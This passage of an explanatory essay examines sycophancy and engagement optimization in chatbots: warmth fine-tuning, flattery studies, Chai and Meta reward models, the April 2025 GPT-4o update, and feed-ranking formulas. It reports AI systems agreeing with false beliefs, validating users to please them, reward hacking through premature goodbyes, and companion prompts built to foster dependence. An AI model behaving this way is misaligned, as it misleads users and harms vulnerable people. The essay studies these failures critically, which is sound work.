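So these reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts, and optimization against them often helped. The 30 to 40 per cent figure may also be too high or too low. The instruction to support the user may have made the prose more encouraging, and the researchers did not control for tone or length, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for style. A few prompts also don't fit the definition. For example, one printed in the paper asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't a false belief.

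### Warmth and error

Tone and agreement may also be linked inside the model. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this without using any reward. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses, from 1,617 conversations donated by users, in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o to imitate the rewrites.

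The warm models made more mistakes on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The increase was largest for medicine, at 8.6 percentage points, and smallest for general knowledge, at 4.9. The researchers also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions:

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
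| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from separate statistical analyses, one of which puts the increase with nothing added at 6.8 points, so small differences between rows mean little. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above the average for any of the four subjects.)

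Fine-tuning can damage a model in many ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

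In the most informative control, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and unemotional. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing the original models to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than fine-tuning them. Warmth therefore seems to be a large part of the cause, although the two styles may differ in other ways, and the team checked only 50 of the warm rewrites for changes in content.

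Nobody had rewarded these models for agreeing. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly often avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns to write warmly also learns to avoid contradiction. If so, raters who dislike false agreement could still make a model more sycophantic by rewarding a friendly tone.

### What flattery does to people

Agreement may do more harm when someone asks for advice about other people than when they ask about muscle. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided against all of these posters, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases on average.

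Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict, imagined being the person in the wrong, and saw an AI answer that either supported that person or did not. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, sycophancy raised people's ratings of how right they were by 2.04 points in the first experiment and 1.04 in the second. It reduced their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship by 1.45 and 0.49 points.

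In both experiments, participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward answers that left people less inclined to apologize.

The experiments measured participants' intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they actually apologized. In the first experiment, the comparison answer told people they were wrong, so part of the difference may reflect criticism rather than flattery. Nobody independently judged the conflicts in the second experiment, so some participants who became more convinced they were right may have been correct.

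*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. The five main studies had 3,075 participants. In one, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic one then expected to need slightly more effort (0.18 standard deviations) to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

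The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned a chatbot used it every other day. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. They did not spend less time with other people, feel less understood by them, lose intellectual humility, or rate themselves more highly relative to the average person. The observed harm was small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure.

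In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. The experiment measured different outcomes from Cheng and colleagues' work, but it adds to the suspicion that the findings depend heavily on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with.

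Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, then choose which to keep talking to. People chose the sycophantic one 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often mentioned objective advice. In the team's earlier study of 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support but no higher for information and practical advice.

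### What the tests count as flattery

Tests of sycophancy measure several different things. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed five common approaches in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* and found that none of the studies measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. They also point out that a model that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" may be unreliable under any kind of pressure, whether or not the change would please anyone.

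Users' accounts of flattery are mixed. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users tested the chatbot by proposing bad business ideas, which it approved. Others, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted affirming replies and valued the support. Although such posts show what people want from a chatbot, they can't establish whether it helped them.

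*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) objects that several tests of "social sycophancy" count validation, positivity and indirect language as warning signs, even though these are also common in receptive disagreement. Psychologists use *receptiveness* for language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. A receptive reply might acknowledge why someone likes a poem and still point out its serious flaws.

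Isley and colleagues examined replies that told Reddit posters they were in the wrong, some written by people and others by four language models. The replies' scores for social sycophancy and receptiveness had a correlation of 0.64. The team then had a language model rewrite the human replies to be more receptive. The rewrites kept the original verdict 97.9 per cent of the time but scored substantially higher for sycophancy.

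In an experiment with 200 people, participants rated receptive rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale, and receptive rewrites of model answers 0.13 points higher. Much of the difference for human comments may come from how harsh Reddit comments are. The preference alone is weak evidence that receptive answers are better, because people also prefer flattering answers. But both versions gave the same unwelcome verdict, so participants weren't rewarding false agreement. They also expected the poster to be more likely to listen to the receptive version, though the experiment didn't test this.

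The objection applies to tests that score tone, but much less to Sharma and colleagues' accuracy tests or Cheng and colleagues' count of answers that explicitly sided with the user. It also doesn't mean developers can safely assume that training for a kinder tone will leave a model's judgment unchanged. Isley and colleagues found that simply prompting models to be more receptive could also make them more deferential, much as warmth training did. Having a model form its own judgment first let it become much more receptive without deferring.

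### Preference data, judges and user profiles

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, addresses the measurement problem by checking whether the user's claim deserves agreement. An automated grader counts an answer as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correction. The grader matched the majority view of three human raters on 92 per cent of 299 examples.

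The team first looked for bias in three datasets of human preferences, including the Anthropic one that Sharma and colleagues had also studied. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer in a pair than the less agreeable one.

| Kind of claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
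| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that people generally reward flattery. Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The raters also differed between collections, with Chatbot Arena recording votes from the public and Community Alignment recruiting people in five countries to capture diverse values.

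A weak preference for agreement can matter once training amplifies it. Excluding ties, the preferred answer in Anthropic's data was the more agreeable one 59 per cent of the time. If a reward model turned this into a uniform advantage for agreement, agreeable answers would score about 0.35 points higher, enough to multiply the odds of agreeing by about 35 at a β of 0.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a model could also learn from many valid claims that agreement in general earns reward, then agree with false ones too.

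Automated judges are another possible source of flattery. Researchers picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed especially likely to make a language model reward sycophancy when it used them to grade responses. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on criteria that emphasized each value, and again on criteria that suppressed it. Emphasizing the values increased inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others, so kind-sounding criteria don't always cause sycophancy.

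Information about the user had the largest effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, with no further training. A model that agrees more when given more information about someone could also treat susceptible users differently from others. But a conversation with a different person also increased inappropriate agreement, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it, so some of the increase seems to come from the presence of personal material, whoever it describes.

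## Training chatbots on users' reactions and time spent

Paid raters are expensive, and they judge answers to questions that mostly aren't their own. A company with a popular chatbot can also record, at almost no cost, whether users tap a heart, ask for a different answer, or stop replying. Several companies have rewarded chatbots based on such reactions and tested the results on large numbers of users.

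### Rewarding the next message

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wanted to make the bots more engaging without paying anyone to rank replies. They argue that social chatbots are meant to entertain, and that people who enjoy talking to one will talk for longer and come back more often.

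The dataset contained 50 million records collected from the app. Each record included a conversation up to one of the bot's replies and what the user did next. In the simplest labeling scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it. A conversation with 100 replies therefore supplies 99 engaging examples and one unengaging one, while a conversation with two replies supplies one of each. As a result, most of the labels come from people who chat a lot. The last reply is also labeled unengaging even if the user stopped for a reason unrelated to the conversation.

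The team trained a version of GPT-2 to predict these labels and used it as the reward model. The chatbot was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that the team had fine-tuned on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data made it bland. For each reply, the app generated four candidates and sent the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-4 sampling. The team did not train the chatbot on these scores.

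Best-of-4 is mild optimization, with a KL divergence of at most about 0.6 nats per reply. Drafting 16 replies instead of four made conversations about 14 per cent longer but took four times as much computing. An artificial delay of one second made conversations 3 per cent shorter, and a delay of two seconds made them 6 per cent shorter.

Chai tested the reward models by randomly assigning users to a bot with or without one. According to the paper's abstract, conversations were up to 70 per cent longer with a reward model, but the largest increase in the results tables is 51 per cent. The paper also has a few unfinished passages, with an "X" where a figure should be. Using ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the increase in conversation length, compared with 5 points for a reward model ten times as large.

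The most informative test lasted 30 days and compared three reward models, each with its own group of new users. One model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would keep the reply instead of pressing the button for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. Chai's retention tests used groups of at least 10,000 users.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
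|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative to having no reward model. If 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the combined label would have raised that to 13.

The label that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is fairly convincing, but the gap between the last two could easily be chance. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, return visits are better evidence of value than session length, which would suggest some of the extra conversation wasn't worth much to users. A simpler explanation is that asking for a new reply is a clear complaint about the old one, whereas people stop chatting for many reasons.

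Star ratings were a weaker signal. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84 per cent of the messages they rated. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1 per cent, which was within the margin of error. Reward models that predicted ratings of at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by 9 to 10 per cent, so avoiding bad replies seems to have been more useful than looking for excellent ones.

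Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, requests for new replies and retention, but not users' welfare, such as whether they felt better or worse, slept less, or later regretted the time they spent. A chatbot that was good company could have produced the same results as one that kept lonely people up until three in the morning.

### Rewarding hearts

Meta tried a signal that users give on purpose, the heart that people can add to a Meta AI chatbot message by pressing and holding it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' priorities. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages receive a heart, but at Meta's scale that is still plenty of data.

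The team also chose hearts because they were linked to retention. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearted messages on the first day was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week, after adjusting for how much they used the chatbot that first day. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5 per cent higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds.

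But only one message in a thousand receives a heart, so a difference of 10 percentage points is huge. If the average rate rose from 0.1 to 0.128 per cent, the odds of staying would rise by only about 0.02 per cent under the same relationship, even if hearts cause people to stay. They may not, since people who give hearts on their first day may be the ones who liked the chatbot from the start.

The reward model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, trained on a million examples. Each example was a single reply labelled by whether it had a heart, instead of the usual comparison between two replies. One in ten had a heart, far more than the natural share, to give the model enough positive cases to learn from. To test the effect of using single replies, the team took Anthropic's collection of paired answers and removed one answer from each pair. A reward model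 trained on the remaining answers was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the better answer than one trained on comparisons.

The finished reward model would score a reply with a heart above one without 85 per cent of the time. However, it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues expected it to be useful only for tone and style. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering out such examples made little difference, so the team relied on a separate safety reward.

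As a check, they scored the output of ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version had produced in live tests. This was good evidence that the reward model could predict hearts for models that hadn't been trained to earn them, but not that hearts would stay connected to good answers once training rewarded them.

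The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Reward models trained on annotators' judgments scored helpfulness, which had a weight of 0.7, and safety, which had a weight of 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one. The team repeatedly sampled four answers, updated the model using the highest-scoring one, and applied a KL penalty. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

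| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts per million prompts rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive version. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase is about 1 to 19 per cent for the moderate version and 19 to 37 per cent for the aggressive one. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many of them.

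Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 per cent for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline. Under the standard formula for converting scores to preferences, that gap corresponds to a predicted 56 per cent chance, approximately, that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52 per cent.

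The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. The chatbot's replies had more exclamation marks and scored higher on a sentiment classifier, although sentiment was not one of the rewards. When a user expressed gratitude, the baseline reply wished them a wonderful rest of their day, while a higher-scoring reply wished them a blessed day filled with joy, love and positivity. When a user said their day was going badly, the baseline reply ended by asking what was on their mind. The higher-scoring reply left out that question, added that tough times are temporary, and offered a list of resources.

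The chatbot also started saying goodbye too soon. In one conversation, the aggressive version kept saying goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The farewells didn't necessarily cause the hearts, but the reward model couldn't distinguish correlation from causation, and training pushed the chatbot towards lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" This is a clear example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal failure.

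Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking of this kind in the moderate version and thought it struck a healthy balance. That seems generous, because the moderate version said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and, like the aggressive version, asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline did. In one of the samples used to compare it with the baseline, it answers a greeting by saying that it was nice chatting.

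Chai's reward would have discouraged early goodbyes, since it counted a reply as a failure if the user didn't respond. Both companies wanted satisfied users, but Chai's reward pushed chatbots to prolong conversations, while the hearts reward pushed them to finish. The hearts reward had its largest effects in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where tone matters a lot to users and insincere expressions of love could perhaps do the most harm.

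### Training characters to be engaging

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta project that developed 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. According to the paper, these models "are optimized directly for product engagement metrics", which are divided into breadth and depth, presumably meaning how many people use the characters and how much they use them.

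The team optimized for usage indirectly, through reward models that scored single replies, because a week's usage doesn't show which replies training should make more likely. The main reward model was based on comparisons by trained annotators, who judged which replies were more engaging. Nie and colleagues found user data too noisy to train this model, even after extensive filtering.

Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five reactions from users: a reply within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They used only the predictions of replies and thumbs-up, and only to help select examples for the chatbot to imitate. They left out hearts, which Han and colleagues had preferred to thumbs-up. They still regard the use of such signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

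To guard against superficial tricks, the team filtered out comparisons between replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, and limited any one character to 3 per cent of conversations in the data. Annotators also marked replies that repeated a stock phrase, a check that might have caught the goodbyes Han and colleagues reported.

Seven of the eight versions released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 8.8 per cent for breadth and 19.4 per cent for depth. Some of this increase may have come from the characters getting better. Over the project, the share of instructions the models followed rose from 59 to 85 per cent, and people may well talk more to a character that stays in role. Nie and colleagues tracked engagement, safety and how well the characters followed their descriptions, so their results can't show whether the longer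 conversations were good for users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind happened in OpenAI's general assistant, which had about 500 million weekly users. Fortune reported that OpenAI's written principles for its models already ruled out flattering users or always agreeing with them, on the grounds that sycophancy erodes trust.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company's engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and tested a handful of the best on some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

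Before a launch, OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to the new model and judge how it behaves, which it calls a "vibe check". A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that HH had felt off, too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. OpenAI says some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy.

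OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, despite a few people's unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The update reached users on 24 and 25 April, and complaints began right away. When one person jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged more serious problems than flattery, including that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

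### Two accounts of the cause

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account published on 2 May, it said that the update had combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation from the teams that examined HH, who found that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

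The two accounts are compatible. Suppose that on a question like the one about muscle turning into fat, the main reward is one point higher for a correction than for agreement, while the thumbs reward is two points higher for agreement. Suppose also that the base model agrees 30 per cent of the time and that β is 0.1.

| Weight on main reward | Weight on thumbs | Overall advantage | Agreement after training |
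|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 for correcting | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 for correcting | 3.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 for agreeing | 76% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how two changes could seem harmless when tested separately and still cause a serious problem together. Either change alone would move the weights from the first row to the second, where the model still corrects nearly everyone. Making both changes would move the weights to the third row. In this example, it is equally true that the changes combined badly and that the developer gave too much weight to what users liked.

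Neither explanation fully accounts for GG, the March release that OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. If so, the extra thumbs reward in April can't have been the only cause. In its first explanation, OpenAI mentioned thumbs feedback as a normal part of its training, so earlier versions may have learned some of the same habits.

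Withdrawing HH therefore didn't end the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Case reports like these can't establish how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or how much of the chatbot's behaviour came from rewarding approval. They do show how serious people's conversations could be with a chatbot shaped partly by thumbs-up ratings.

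### What a return visit shows

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. The company says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said it tracks return visits because they are a sign that people find ChatGPT "useful enough to come back to".

This argument is reasonable. People keep returning to a good dictionary because it is useful, and few would call that manipulation. One flattering answer is also less likely to bring a user back than to earn a thumbs-up, because the user has time before returning to find out whether the advice worked.

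But the GPT-4o update, called HH, is a counterexample, because it did well on whether users came back daily and still had to be withdrawn. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use a chatbot more, so this doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, but it suggests that frequent use is a poor sign that someone is doing well.

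Slingshot AI improves Ash, a mental health support chatbot, by rewriting its system prompt instead of retraining the model (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, *SAGE*, 2026). AI agents study recent conversations and propose new prompts, and the company tests one to three of them on real users for about 48 hours. It then keeps the prompt that most increases the share of users who return the next day, or the old prompt if none increases it.

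Zhu and colleagues give three reasons for using next-day retention instead of a clinical measure such as the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression. First, software records retention automatically, while questionnaires are a burden on users, and those who stop answering may differ from those who continue. Second, a chatbot can't help people who don't come back. Third, Ash users who engaged more also improved more on the PHQ-9.

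The argument depends mostly on the second reason, which is open to the same doubt as Meta's link between hearts and retention. People may keep using Ash because they are getting better. Even if using Ash helps, a prompt that brings people back more often may not help them more. Next-day retention also counts a useful conversation as a failure if the person sleeps well and doesn't need another one the next day.

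Slingshot has safeguards that OpenAI lacked in April 2025. Clinicians review the candidate prompts, and the company rejects any that do worse on its tests for safety or sycophancy, however many users they bring back. Multiplying the measured gains from eight rounds of prompt selection gave a 29.4 per cent increase in next-day retention. But in each round Slingshot chose the prompt that looked best in a short, noisy test, which favours lucky results. After correcting for this, Zhu and colleagues put the gain at 13.2 per cent. Only two of the eight rounds were convincing on their own.

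### Seconds, signals and daily users

In August 2025, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* quoted a new statement from OpenAI: "We’re not trying to maximize the time you spend with ChatGPT." The company wanted people to use ChatGPT only when it was helpful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that two months later, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

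The statement and the goal don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can seek more daily users without wanting each of them to stay longer. But staff get no credit toward a daily-user target when someone sensibly decides not to open the app. OpenAI also aimed for ChatGPT to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but it fell short, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

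In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that he told employees in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. They link an earlier shift towards such feedback to both GPT-4o's sycophancy and a large rise in daily users. Altman reportedly believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of using this feedback and could now gain the benefits.

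Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* reports that the same memo said OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena. That leaderboard ranks models by which of two answers users prefer, so a company that trains models to do well on it is again optimizing for users' approval.

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that Musk promoted a metric called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting during 2025. The metric recorded in detail how long people spent talking to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Musk and xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions.

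Siddiqui and colleagues don't report that xAI used these seconds as a training reward, but the company could pursue them more directly by writing instructions. The system prompt for Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion, told it to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's undivided adoration. Another companion's instructions asked for a connection that left users "breathless and wanting more right now". A third prompt recommended asking a fun question or telling a random story whenever the conversation stalled. People can read such instructions and object to them, but they may not notice a habit that a model has learned from millions of clicks unless they look for it.

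Grok later rose from dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps to the top ten. Its average daily downloads were 72 per cent higher in early January 2026 than in the same part of December, but this was when Grok was attracting worldwide attention for producing sexualized images of real women, so it would be a mistake to credit the companions or the metric with the rise.

OpenAI has since tried to reduce at least one pattern in ChatGPT's answers that could prolong conversations. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* reports that the company was reducing "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. This presumably means ending answers by hinting at something interesting the user could ask for next.

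### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to retire GPT-4o. Users protested, and within days Altman promised to keep the old model for paying customers. The company later moved the retirement to 13 February 2026. By then, it said, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates this at about 100,000 people. The real number may have been several times higher, since the estimate assumes 100 million daily users and ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in 2025.

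Some users pleaded with Altman, and thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived during a live interview with him. Others tried to build their own copies through the access OpenAI still sold to software developers. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot might help some isolated people practise social skills, and that some users could grieve for the model as they would for a friend.

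These protests cast doubt on the idea that asking people what they want would correct the errors of engagement metrics. Many of these users had presumably thought about what they were losing, and what they said they wanted matched their behaviour. They may have been right that the model was good for them, since a model that flatters people can also comfort them. Or they may have misjudged its effects, like the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who gave higher ratings to the answers that left them less willing to apologize.

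OpenAI responded by taking the preference for GPT-4o's warmth into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it now lets users adjust warmth and enthusiasm and choose styles such as "friendly". These settings accommodate different preferences, but if Ibrahim and colleagues' results for warmth training also apply to them, some users who increase the warmth will also get more agreement with their mistakes.

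## Building a feed that ranks by predicted engagement

Meta and Chai used hearts and replies to shape what a chatbot writes. Social media companies had already used similar signals for years to decide which existing posts each person sees. A typical feed, such as X's, gathers candidate posts, predicts how the user will respond to each, and ranks them by a combined score. Engineers add further rules, such as a limit on posts from one author. The system then logs what the user does, and the model learns from those logs for the next round of predictions.

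According to Meta's *Ranking and content*, Facebook starts with every new post from a user's friends, Pages and Groups, leaves out those flagged for breaking its rules, and considers thousands of signals about each of the rest. X also recommends posts from strangers, which gives it far too many candidates for this, so it first runs a search that takes less computation. One network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. If the first number stood for gardening and the second for football, a user at (0.9, 0.1) would get a total of 0.72 with a gardening post at (0.8, 0) and 0.1 with a football post at (0, 1). Real lists are much longer, and their numbers rarely have such clear meanings.

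The predicted responses can be right or wrong. If the model gives many posts a 3 per cent chance of a reply, about three in a hundred of them should get one. No log can show in the same way how much a reply is worth. Somebody at the company has to decide that by giving each action a weight. The system multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results, so the weights are where the operator's values enter the formula:

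score = Σ weight × probability

They also enter through the list of actions. Software can record a reply but not the regret someone feels an hour later about having wasted the evening, so regret effectively has a weight of zero.

### Two posts under Twitter's weights

On 31 March 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula for ranking posts by predicted engagement, according to *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Twitter stored the formula's weights separately from the ranking code because it changed them so often, and it had already updated the published file once by the time Narayanan wrote.

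Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 12 for a click through to a profile. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* has the same figures for likes and replies. (CSMaP equates a reply with 27 retweets, but 27 is the ratio of replies to likes. A reply has the weight of 13.5 retweets.)

Suppose post A is a photograph of a neighbour's new puppy, and post B announces that anyone who reclines their seat on a plane is selfish. The model expects a particular user to react like this:

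| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Points from likes | Points from replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.0675 | 0.1175 |
| Post B | 3% | 3% | 0.015 | 0.405 | 0.42 |

Post B scores much higher, although the user is more than three times as likely to like the puppy. This can happen without anyone at Twitter wanting arguments, because the formula weights a furious reply the same as a kind one and reclining seats draw more replies.

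With a weight of 0.5 on likes, B comes first at any reply weight above 1.4, the value of just under three likes, so the weight needn't be as high as 13.5. Only the ratios between weights matter, so multiplying every weight by ten would leave the order of the feed unchanged.

Twitter's formula also lowered the scores of posts that the user seemed likely to reject, for instance by pressing "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed this because it lets people improve their feeds with a little effort. Other rules had nothing to do with what the user wanted. For example, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The effect on reach depended on the competing posts and on how users responded, so these posts didn't necessarily reach two to four times as many people.

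### YouTube moves from clicks to minutes

YouTube originally promoted the videos that people were most likely to click on. In 2012 it switched to promoting videos by watch time, and told video makers that its old approach had rewarded videos for attracting clicks even when they didn't hold viewers. A misleading thumbnail, for example, can attract clicks to a video that doesn't deliver what it promised. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in 2021 that views fell by 20 per cent as soon as the change launched, but YouTube continued to use watch time.

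Three Google engineers, Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, explained in 2016 how a later version predicted watch time. Their model learned to tell the occasions when someone clicked on a recommended video from those when nobody did, but each click counted in proportion to the minutes watched. If YouTube shows a video *N* times, and *k* people click and watch for *T* minutes altogether, the odds that the model learns are

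odds = *T* / (*N* − *k*)

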